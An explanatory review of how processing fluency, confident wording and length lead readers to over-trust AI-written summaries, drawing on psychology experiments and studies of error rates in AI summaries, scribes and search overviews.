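# Why polished AI summaries displace checking: processing fluency, anchoring and satisficing

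## What does a reader judge when reading a summary instead of the source?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can condense a long text into a few paragraphs within seconds, and many people now first encounter documents as summaries. Search engines place a machine-written summary above the links. Office software writes up meetings, and "ambient scribes" in clinics turn a consultation into a note for the doctor to sign. Google's search summaries have over 2 billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026). Roughly 60% of Americans read AI search summaries, according to a Pew Research Center report cited in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026).

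A summary saves time because its reader can skip the source, which is the document, record or set of pages the summary condenses. A reader who skips the source judges it without having read it.

Three findings from cognitive psychology may explain why readers who could check the source often don't, or check it badly. Text tends to seem more true when it feels easy to take in, an ease psychologists call processing fluency, and this would make readers more likely to believe the summary. People also tend to stop looking once they have something good enough (satisficing), which would affect whether they go on to the source. Finally, the first value or account people see tends to pull their later judgements towards it (anchoring), which would affect how they read the source if they do open it. All three findings predate language models, so experiments are needed to test how well they apply to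 machine-written summaries.

### What is on the page, and what is not

Suppose the same fault has appeared at three of a company's sites, and its engineers write a 40-page incident report. On page 31 they note that they have tested the repair at only one of the three. The operations manager receives a well-organised, jargon-free AI summary, which includes the sentence "The engineers found the fault and repaired it." She has to decide whether to restart all three sites.

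A reader can judge whether the summary is clear, coherent, and consistent with what she already knows about the sites. It does well on all three. But the same summary would also fit a different report, in which the engineers had tested the repair at every site, so she can't tell from the summary, however carefully she reads it, which report it came from.

A reader who knows what a type of document should contain can still notice when something is missing. A manager who has read many incident reports, for example, might ask why the summary doesn't mention testing. But such hunches are not very reliable. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 people, most of whom had doctorates or were working towards one. Some abstracts were written by people, some by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old language model, and some by people and then edited by the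 model. One participant complained that an abstract gave no results and took it for machine work, but a human had written it. Participants identified three of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts they saw without a label. They rated these unlabelled abstracts well above neutral for clarity, but their trust ratings did not differ reliably from neutral, so clear prose alone did not win these readers over.

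### How a summary can fail

A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it and it omits nothing that would change the reader's decision. A material error is a mistake or omission that would change that decision. Both definitions depend on the reader. The missing line from page 31 is material for the manager who must restart the sites, but not for a colleague who only wants to know whether the engineers have identified the fault.

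Researchers sort summary errors in different ways. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten categories for summaries of financial texts, including swapped names, wrong numbers and dropped qualifiers. Five broader categories are enough for this section.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | How it might look in the invented incident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The summary contains a claim with no basis in the source | "An outside inspector approved the repair," when the report mentions no inspector |
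| Contradiction | The summary conflicts with the source | "The engineers tested the repair at all three sites" |
| Omission | Something that matters is missing | Nothing about testing |
| Overgeneralisation | A limited finding becomes a broad one | "The repair works" |
| Change of tone | The facts stay, but their certainty or emphasis shifts | The engineers "expect" the repair to hold; in the summary it "will hold" |

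One sentence can mislead in more than one way. "The engineers found the fault and repaired it" omits the limited testing and also overstates the result for a reader thinking about all three sites.

Contradiction is the easiest kind of summary error to prove and seems to be among the rarer ones. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) reports an automated comparison of meeting summaries with reference lists of facts, which produced 5,619 labels for unsupported claims, 2,200 for missing points, 131 for changed certainty and 114 for contradiction. Most of the unsupported claims came from one part of the test set, public White House material, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. GPT-5.1 wrote the most and left out the least, but it also produced the most unsupported or inaccurate claims, while the terser GPT-4.1 mini missed more. Asking for a fuller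 summary may therefore reduce omissions but add unsupported or inaccurate claims.

Changes of tone are harder to count because they can occur without altering any facts. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for marking errors in summaries of conversations, includes a category for distorted viewpoints.

A summary can omit the central facts of its source. Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) reports that, across prompts and models, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average. In one set of 20 summaries, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 failed to mention the collision. Someone who had only those 19 would have had no reason to suspect one. Video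 is probably harder for these systems than text, so the 51.6% figure shouldn't be taken as a rate for documents.

There is also evidence that the better models have nearly stopped inventing things in some narrow tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered set questions about cancer research papers and neither invented nor distorted anything in 75 instances. They still omitted material, and the larger models generally omitted more than the smaller ones. One study of extraction is not enough to establish that this pattern is general. If it is, the remaining errors will increasingly be omissions, which a reader cannot see from the summary alone.

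### Broadened conclusions in summaries of research

The most thorough study of overgeneralisation is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles, which yielded 4,900 summaries. Two coders marked each text's conclusions as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it referred to a whole category without any quantity ("patients benefit"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and largely agreed with the first two.

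Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. After a plain request for a summary, 40 of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one, compared with 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models generalised least, and their difference from the originals was not statistically significant. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise new medical research for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

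When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its odds fell.

Some of this broadening surely would not matter to a reader. ChatGPT changed one trial's finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats to a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them, and few people would act differently on the second version. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original wording and did not ask whether the evidence warranted the broader claim, so their figures count broadened conclusions, not material errors.

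Researchers found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, all of which a prescribing doctor might want. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one sees that it has changed the meaning. Readers may also interpret the same sentence differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims, and described their interpretations as misaligned.

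The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's systems may do better or worse. Within the sample, newer models mostly did worse than older ones.

### How often current summaries contain errors

The best 2026 figure for how often AI summaries contain errors comes from medicine. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one against the transcript. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Two clinicians who checked separate samples blind upheld 32 of 33 surviving errors. The errors included physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. The rate is 24.8% without invented patient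 identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Fox works at Composo, which makes none of the three scribes.

A third is a reasonable working estimate of the share of notes that contain an error, but it depends heavily on how strict the check is. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, their reviewing model confirmed 79.0% of candidate errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

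Studies of Google's search summaries differ by a similarly wide margin. Xu and Iqbal broke summaries from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims and found 11.0% unsupported by the pages that Google cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers only medical searches, and its automated checker judged 52.9% of the directly cited statements unsupported. Medical questions may well be harder, but different checking standards alone could produce much of that gap. Another widely quoted figure, that AI assistants get news wrong 45% of the time, is the share of over 3,000 answers to news questions in which journalists found a significant problem, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. Those answers were not summaries of a given document.

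Readers without the source are more likely to miss errors that don't show in the prose. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated human-written summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries scored higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. For coherence, GPT and Claude scored higher than the humans, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The gaps are modest but unhelpful for these readers, who can see that a summary is coherent but can't check it against the source. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI claimed that the most professional-looking chatbot answers were also the most likely to hide factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with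 its own AI model, so the claim deserves caution until someone repeats the work.

### Calibration and discrimination

If errors are fairly common and often invisible, a reader's confidence can go wrong in two separate ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that the reader's stated confidence doesn't closely match the share of answers that are right. It can also have poor discrimination, meaning that the reader is little more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, whatever their overall level of confidence.

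Suppose a reader sees ten summaries and is 80% confident that each is right, but only six are. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points, since her success rate is 60%. She is also equally confident in the right and wrong summaries, so she has not distinguished between them.

Suppose someone warns her about AI errors and she lowers her confidence in every summary to 60%. She is now perfectly calibrated but still has zero discrimination, so if she had time to check four sources, she would have to pick them at random. A second reader who is 90% confident in each of the six good summaries and 15% confident in each of the four bad ones also averages 60%, but he knows which four sources to check.

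## Why does text that is easy to read seem more true?

Readers who can't open every source need another way to judge a summary. One signal people use, mostly without noticing, is processing fluency, or how easy the text feels to read. In experiments going back to 1977, people have rated statements as more likely to be true when they were easier to take in. The effect is small to moderate, and most of the evidence comes from single trivia statements, so applying it to summaries takes some care.

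### How ease turns into belief

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, group the things that make text easy to read into repetition, patterns absorbed from earlier material, and features of the text itself. Someone who has just seen a word is more likely to recognise it when an experimenter partly hides it. Someone who has studied strings of letters built on a hidden rule is quicker to read new strings that follow the same rule. Text is also easier to read when it contrasts strongly with its background, rhymes, uses common words, or has sentences that follow from one another. A well-written summary has several of these advantages.

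Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences*, argue that speed at different stages of perception adds up to a single feeling of ease. A reader can tell that a text is easy to read, but can't tell from that feeling whether the ease comes from clear type, a familiar phrase or a sound argument.

People interpret the feeling of ease according to the question they are asked. They may take it as a sign that they have seen a word before, or that the word stayed on the screen longer. Their interpretation also depends on how easy they expected the word to be. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people read real words, pronounceable nonsense such as "hension", and awkward nonsense such as "stofwus". They were most likely to falsely remember seeing a word when it was pronounceable nonsense. People expect real words to be easy to read but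 don't expect this of nonsense, and they seem to have explained the unexpected ease by assuming they had seen the word before.

People judging whether a claim is true may ask whether it fits what they already know, is internally consistent, comes from a credible source, is believed by others and is supported by evidence. Each of these checks takes effort, so it is tempting to judge the claim by how easy it is to read instead. This shortcut often gives the right answer, because claims that contradict themselves or conflict with what the reader knows tend to be harder to read.

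The shortcut fails through misattribution, which means crediting a feeling to the wrong cause. In the invented incident summary, the sentence "The engineers found the fault and repaired it" reads easily because it uses short, common words and leaves out the awkward part about testing. The operations manager misattributes that ease if she takes it as a sign that the sentence matches what happened at her three sites.

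### The experiments on repetition and contrast

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, and some statements appeared in every session. Truth ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, but stayed the same for the others. This is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge statements as more true when they are repeated.

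Memory of the statements and trust in the experimenter probably don't fully explain why participants believe repeated statements more. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants heard statements from a man and a woand were told that one of the two always spoke the truth and the other never did. Later, participants could no longer recall who had said what, but they were still more likely to accept the liar's statements than statements they had never heard.

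*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. The average effect was d = 0.39 when researchers compared a statement's second rating with its first, and d = 0.50 when they compared repeated statements with new ones, where d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. As a rough guide, d = 0.50 means that a repeated statement picked at random would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if repetition had no effect. The literature has since grown to 182 studies with 31,184 participants, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026). In most of these studies, researchers repeated trivia word for word within a single session.

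Readers usually meet a summary only once, so experiments that make text easier to read without repeating it are more relevant here. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true significantly more often, although the colour was unrelated to the geography.

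That effect was only d = 0.13, about a quarter of the effect of repetition. By the same rough guide, readers would judge the clearer statement truer about 54 times in 100. For a summary that a reader sees once, this is a better starting guess than the repetition figure. But it could easily be too low, because the gap between a tangled report and a clear summary is surely wider than the gap between green and blue print.

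### Readers who know better

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a false statement made people believe it more, even when they knew the correct answer. They used statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" and checked which facts each participant knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only affected people who didn't know the answer.

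They explained the result with a model of the order in which people do things. In a fluency-first model, a reader who finds a statement easy answers "true" and searches her memory only if it doesn't feel easy. In a knowledge-first model she searches her memory first and goes by ease only if the search fails. Let K be the chance that her memory supplies the answer, F the chance that ease settles the matter, and G the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. Her chance of calling a false statement true is then:

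- F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G if fluency comes first
- (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G] if knowledge comes first

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 90%, G is 50%, and repetition raises F from 10% to 30%. Her chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 14.5% to 33.5% under the fluency-first model, but only from 5.5% to 6.5% under the knowledge-first model.

The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better than the knowledge-first model. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found that the comparison was flawed, because the data could not determine the values of some parameters in the knowledge-first model. After the paper fixed this and allowed for falsehoods being harder to reject than truths are to confirm, both models fitted the existing data about equally well. Its two new experiments with 324 people, designed to tell the models apart, favoured the knowledge-first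 model. Clear knowledge probably protects people better than the 2015 paper suggested.

This is less reassuring for readers of summaries than it sounds. The operations manager can't search her memory for the repair tests, because she would have learned about them by reading the report. K is therefore zero, and the two models make the same prediction.

Enjoying effortful thought doesn't seem to protect people much from this effect. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* reports five experiments that compared people by how much they enjoy such thinking. Those who enjoyed it most were, if anything, more susceptible to repetition when they had no warning. The researchers suggest that thinking about a statement may make it easier to take in later.

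### Rival explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why repeated statements seem true, and the leading explanations have different implications for text the reader has never seen.

| Explanation | Why a repeated statement seems true | What follows for a new, well-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The statement feels known, and people tend to trust what they know | It gains where its subject or phrasing already feels familiar |
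| Learned cue | Experience has taught people that easy statements are usually true | It gains from any kind of ease, including clear prose, until experience teaches otherwise |
| Coherent references in memory | The first encounter left memories that match the statement and agree with one another | It gains where it matches what the reader already remembers, and polish alone adds nothing |

The colour experiment suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation, since printing text in blue adds nothing to what a reader remembers about Chile. The result is more compatible with an explanation based on familiarity, because people can mistake any kind of ease for familiarity.

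The learned-cue explanation has the most direct support. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours." For one group, the true statements were always in easy-to-read colours and the false ones in hard-to-read colours. For the other group, the colours were reversed. Everyone then judged obscure statements. The first group was more likely to believe the easy-to-read ones, as usual, but the second group was more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones. The reversal carried over to statements made easier by repetition instead of colour. Later researchers have had less success getting this kind of learning to transfer from one kind of ease to another.

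But ease of reading can't be the only reason a statement seems more true. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports that merely telling people a statement had been repeated affected how true they thought it was, even though this doesn't make the statement any easier to read.

For unrepeated text, the learned-cue explanation seems the best of the three, though it is also the most worrying for people who rely on polished summaries. Familiarity probably contributes too. People are more inclined to believe a new claim when its words often occur together, and language models readily produce such combinations because they learn to predict likely words. This may make machine-written claims more believable even on first reading, though that is an inference from experiments on other text.

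### When ease is a useful cue

Going by ease is sensible as long as true text is more often easy to read than false text. Suppose that 70% of the claims a reader meets are true, and that a true claim is twice as likely as a false one to be easy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that an easy claim is true:

P(true | easy) = (0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.82

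Suppose a reader sees 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. If 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones are easy to read, then 420 true claims and 90 false ones are easy, so about 82% of the easy claims are true. Only 57% of the 490 hard claims are true. Ease of reading therefore helps this reader somewhat in telling true claims from false ones, and if she has time to check only a few, she should start with the hard ones.

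Now suppose a machine rewrites all 1,000 claims so that each is easy to read, without changing its meaning. Ease no longer helps a reader tell true claims from false ones, so she should be 70% confident in each one. If she keeps her old habit, she will be 82% confident in each, which is 12 points too high. Learning to ignore ease would bring her confidence back to 70%, but she would still have lost a way to tell true claims from false ones.

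Reber and Unkelbach defend the use of fluency on different grounds. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so the chance that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those a person has met. They count fluency as a valid cue if that share is above half. They think it usually is, because speakers mostly try to tell the truth, and because a fact has one true version but many false ones, so no single false version should come up as often. They also cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and a peer-reviewed site that found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases on both.

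By this standard, ease would still be a valid cue for the reader of the 1,000 rewritten claims, because 70% of them are true. But the standard is low. It supports leaning towards "true" when in doubt, and gives no reason to be more confident in an easy claim than in the average claim. Whether ease is a valid cue also depends heavily on which statements are counted. A reviewer of their paper imagined a pool of all possible statements, of which only one in 1,000 was true. Even if a third of the true statements were fluent and only one in 1,000 of the false ones were, a fluent statement would have only a 25% chance of being true.

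The 12-point figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Reber and Unkelbach note that we know little about how often easy statements are true in ordinary life, and real readers may rely on ease less than the imaginary reader does. In one experiment they cite, 71 students judged difficult trivia statements they had seen half an hour earlier and called 58.7% of them true, about nine points above 50%.

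Machine-written text is not all equally easy to read, and a badly confused summary may still read badly. But in ratings collected by Liu and colleagues, GPT and Claude summaries scored higher than human ones for coherence and lower for faithfulness, which suggests that a summary can be coherent without being faithful to its source.

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review evidence that ease of reading has more influence when it contrasts with something harder. If people read only polished summaries, they might stop noticing the polish, and its effect might fade. But most people also read contracts, forms and 40-page reports, so a summary still benefits from being easier to read than its source.

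Readers could also learn that smooth prose is no longer a good sign of truth, as Unkelbach's participants did from statements they already knew to be true or false. But readers who never open the source rarely find out which summaries were wrong, so they have little to learn from.

### Where the effect weakens

People rely less on a feeling of ease when they know where it comes from. Readers who realise that an awkward font is slowing them down stop judging the text more harshly for being hard to read. Similarly, Reber and Unkelbach note that people usually assume a city whose name they recognise is larger than one they don't, but not in the case of Chernobyl, because they know it is famous for its nuclear accident. By analogy, a reader who remembers that language models write smoothly about everything might give the smoothness less weight. Warning people beforehand that some statements will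 be false also weakens the illusory truth effect, though it doesn't remove it. A warning given after they have read the statements makes no detectable difference.

*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, raises the question of whether ease matters at all for realistic material. It concerns the ease of thinking up reasons. In classic experiments of this kind, people who had to list many examples of their own assertive behaviour found it hard, and tended to rate themselves as less assertive than people who had to list only a few. The preprint tested whether the same thing happens with news. In the experiment, 128 people saw six headlines, three real and three fake, chosen because students in a pilot test had found them neither clearly credible nor clearly implausible. Participants wrote either two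 or six reasons why each headline might be true, or why it might be false, and then rated its credibility from 1 to 9.

Writing six reasons felt harder than writing two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility. People who had argued for the headlines rated them as more credible than people who had argued against them, with averages of 4.92 and 3.65. In a second experiment, 135 people wrote reasons in favour, some with only 20 seconds per reason. The number of reasons again made no reliable difference, and neither did the time limit. Headlines that felt more familiar seemed more credible, with a correlation of about 0.40 in the first experiment. But the researchers measured familiarity and did not vary it, so the headlines may have felt familiar for reasons that also made them believable.

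The null result is limited in several ways. Even the "easy" task was hard, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9, compared with 8.00 for the hard one. Participants may also have felt that their ratings ought to match the reasons they had just written. An analysis that pooled comparable groups from both experiments had a good chance of detecting a medium effect of about d = 0.53, but would probably have missed one as small as the effect of print colour. Thinking up reasons is also a different activity from reading. The preprint provides decent evidence against a large effect of this particular kind of ease on news judgements, but little evidence about the effect of clear prose.

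There is some evidence that ease can go with better judgement. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,019 people. Before trying to spot misinformation, some read a message in simple or complicated language, and others listed either two or eight leaders of technology companies. The simpler tasks felt easier. People who felt more ease were more confident in their ability to understand current events, and the more confident people were better at telling true from false. The researchers assigned the tasks at random, but the links from ease to confidence and from confidence to performance are associations, so confidence may not have caused the better performance. The ease also came from an earlier task and not from the claims themselves. A reader who feels capable after an easy task may look harder at what comes next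 and still trust a claim too much because it is easy to read.

### From single statements to summaries

Most of these experiments used single statements, and none of the classic ones tested summaries. The effect could be stronger in a summary, because sentences that follow smoothly from one another make reading easier in a way that an isolated statement about Chile cannot. It could also be weaker, because people rely less on how easy something feels when the subject matters to them and they have time to think. A manager deciding whether to restart three sites presumably cares more about the answer than a student judging trivia.

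The experiments don't show whether ease of reading also makes a text seem complete, because they measured only whether people believed a sentence was true. It could plausibly have that effect, since an account that flows well gives readers no hint that something is missing. To test this, researchers would have to ask readers how complete they think a text is, as well as how true.

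## Do length, polish and confident wording make people overrate AI text?

People are more inclined to believe an AI when its answers are longer or more confidently worded, but neither length nor confidence helps them much in telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on polish is weaker. Simple, smooth AI prose sometimes increases trust slightly, but an "AI-generated" label can cancel the increase, and few experiments have varied smoothness alone.

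### What readers can tell from an AI's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025). The researchers showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, at levels from high school to professional exams, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read what the model had written about each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

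The researchers compared these estimates with what they call the model's confidence, a figure that users don't normally see. A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, so the researchers could read off how much probability it put on each of the answers A, B, C and D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and read off the probability of "true".

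Discrimination was measured as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer got the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while a typical reader among the 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into bands by confidence. For each band, they calculated the gap between average confidence and the percentage of answers that were right. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of ratings. Suppose 60 ratings average 90% confidence but only 60% of those answers are right, while another 40 ratings average 50% confidence and half of those answers are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 percentage points. With GPT-3.5's answers, the readers' error was about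 29 points, mostly from overconfidence. It was almost the same whether or not people thought they knew the topic well.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected the models' usual performance would have been too confident here, though the same confidence might have been about right elsewhere. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the discrimination score, because that score doesn't depend on a reader's overall level of confidence.

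### The nine styles

In the second part of the study, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." No participant saw the same question twice, and each question appeared about equally often in every style.

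Confident wording strongly affected people's confidence. They were least confident when the model's wording was unsure, more confident when it was somewhat sure, and most confident when it was sure. This held for all three models.

Length mattered too. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The factor was over 100 for the difference between short explanations and nine-word answers, and 25 for the difference between long and short explanations. But longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word answers, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

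Both scores are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned confident and hesitant wording regardless of how good the answer was. Readers who trusted an answer because it included "I am sure" were relying on wording unrelated to its quality.

Longer answers may still help up to a point. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) measured how often people agreed with a model's right answers and rejected its wrong ones. They did better with medium-length answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. People were also correct much more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, as you would expect if they tended to agree with it. Short answers may give readers too little to check, while the extra sentences in long answers may add more reassurance than checkable content.

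### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people follow the wording, better wording should improve their judgement. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a rule that chose the wording based on the model's confidence. Readers should see "not sure" below a first cut-off, "somewhat sure" between the first and second, and "sure" above the second.

They tested this rule in a simulation, not a new experiment. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those where the participant happened to have seen the wording that the rule would have chosen. Readers' calibration and discrimination were both better than with ordinary explanations, for all three models. Readers were still generally less well calibrated than the models.

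The result is encouraging, but nobody in the study read a series of answers whose hedges were reliable, so it doesn't show how people would react to matched wording over time. They might learn to rely on the hedges more, or they might get used to them and stop noticing them.

Better-calibrated confidence also didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording didn't change this accuracy, because people who suspected an answer was wrong usually didn't know the right one. The instructions for the trivia questions also prohibited looking anything up. A reader who has the source can do more with a well-placed "not sure", because she can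 start checking there.

The wording can only be as informative as the confidence behind it. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, but newer results are not dramatically better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published scores for how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and finds that they mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation, a model that scores 0.71 and is wrong 25% of the time can cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, but this also removes 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, that leaves about 36 right answers and two wrong ones.

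*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercial models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A confidence cut-off tuned on easy questions would therefore accept too many wrong answers on hard ones. Models that reason at length before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

Summaries pose a further problem because a hedge can only qualify a claim that the summary includes. In the invented incident summary, a model could state "The engineers found the fault and repaired it" with full, justified confidence and still leave out the limited testing. Wording that matches the model's confidence might flag a doubtful claim, but it can't flag an omission unless the model also estimates how likely it is to have left out something important. Steyvers and colleagues tested questions with a single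 right answer, so their results don't cover this case.

### Ease, stated confidence and length

Ease of reading, confident wording and length are different properties of a text, and the incident summary could vary in each. So not all of this is more evidence for processing fluency, the subject of the previous section.

| Cue | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | "The engineers repaired the fault" | "Remediation of the fault condition was effected by engineering personnel" |
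| Stated confidence | "The repair will hold" | "The repair may hold" |
| Length | One sentence on the repair | A paragraph on how the engineers traced the fault, ordered the part and fitted it |

A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word answer, so if people had simply gone by ease, the nine-word answers should have done better. The explanation might have made the answer easier to understand, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't measure ease, so their length result is not by itself evidence of fluency. They suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a rough guide to accuracy. Alternatively, people may have found the reasons convincing. This could explain much of the difference between short explanations and nine-word answers, which gave no reasons. It could also explain some of the difference between short and long explanations, because the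 long ones had room for more reasons.

Length, polish and confident wording are hard to separate. Adding "may" or "somewhat" to a sentence makes it less confident, slightly longer and slightly harder to read. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers made a chatbot's answers warmer or tailored them to the user. Tailoring added 21 words on average, and both changes made the answers easier to read. Neither length nor ease of reading predicted how far the chatbot persuaded people, which counts somewhat against the idea that longer or easier text is always more persuasive. But length and ease of reading changed along with warmth and tailoring, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any of them.

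Models can also make text sound more confident without being asked to. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed scientific texts from one AI to another about a hundred times. Hedged language became more assertive, and readers found the final versions more credible than the originals. Readers also found a text that was assertive from the start more credible after this process, so the lost hedges can't be the whole explanation. General polish may account for the rest. What readers said they would do did not change in proportion to the gain in credibility.

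### Does simpler prose earn more trust?

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how easy AI summaries are to read. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists for a short statement of their paper's significance for non-specialists. Markowitz had GPT-4 write such statements from 800 abstracts. GPT-4's statements used more common words than the scientists' and were easier to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

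He then showed 274 people statements from the five pairs that differed most in their use of common words. Each person read three statements, some by GPT-4 and some by scientists, and rated each statement's writer on a seven-point scale. Credibility averaged 4.72 for the GPT-4 versions and 4.47 for the scientists' own versions, while trustworthiness averaged 4.70 and 4.42. Readers also rated the writers of the simpler texts as less intelligent, by 0.15 points.

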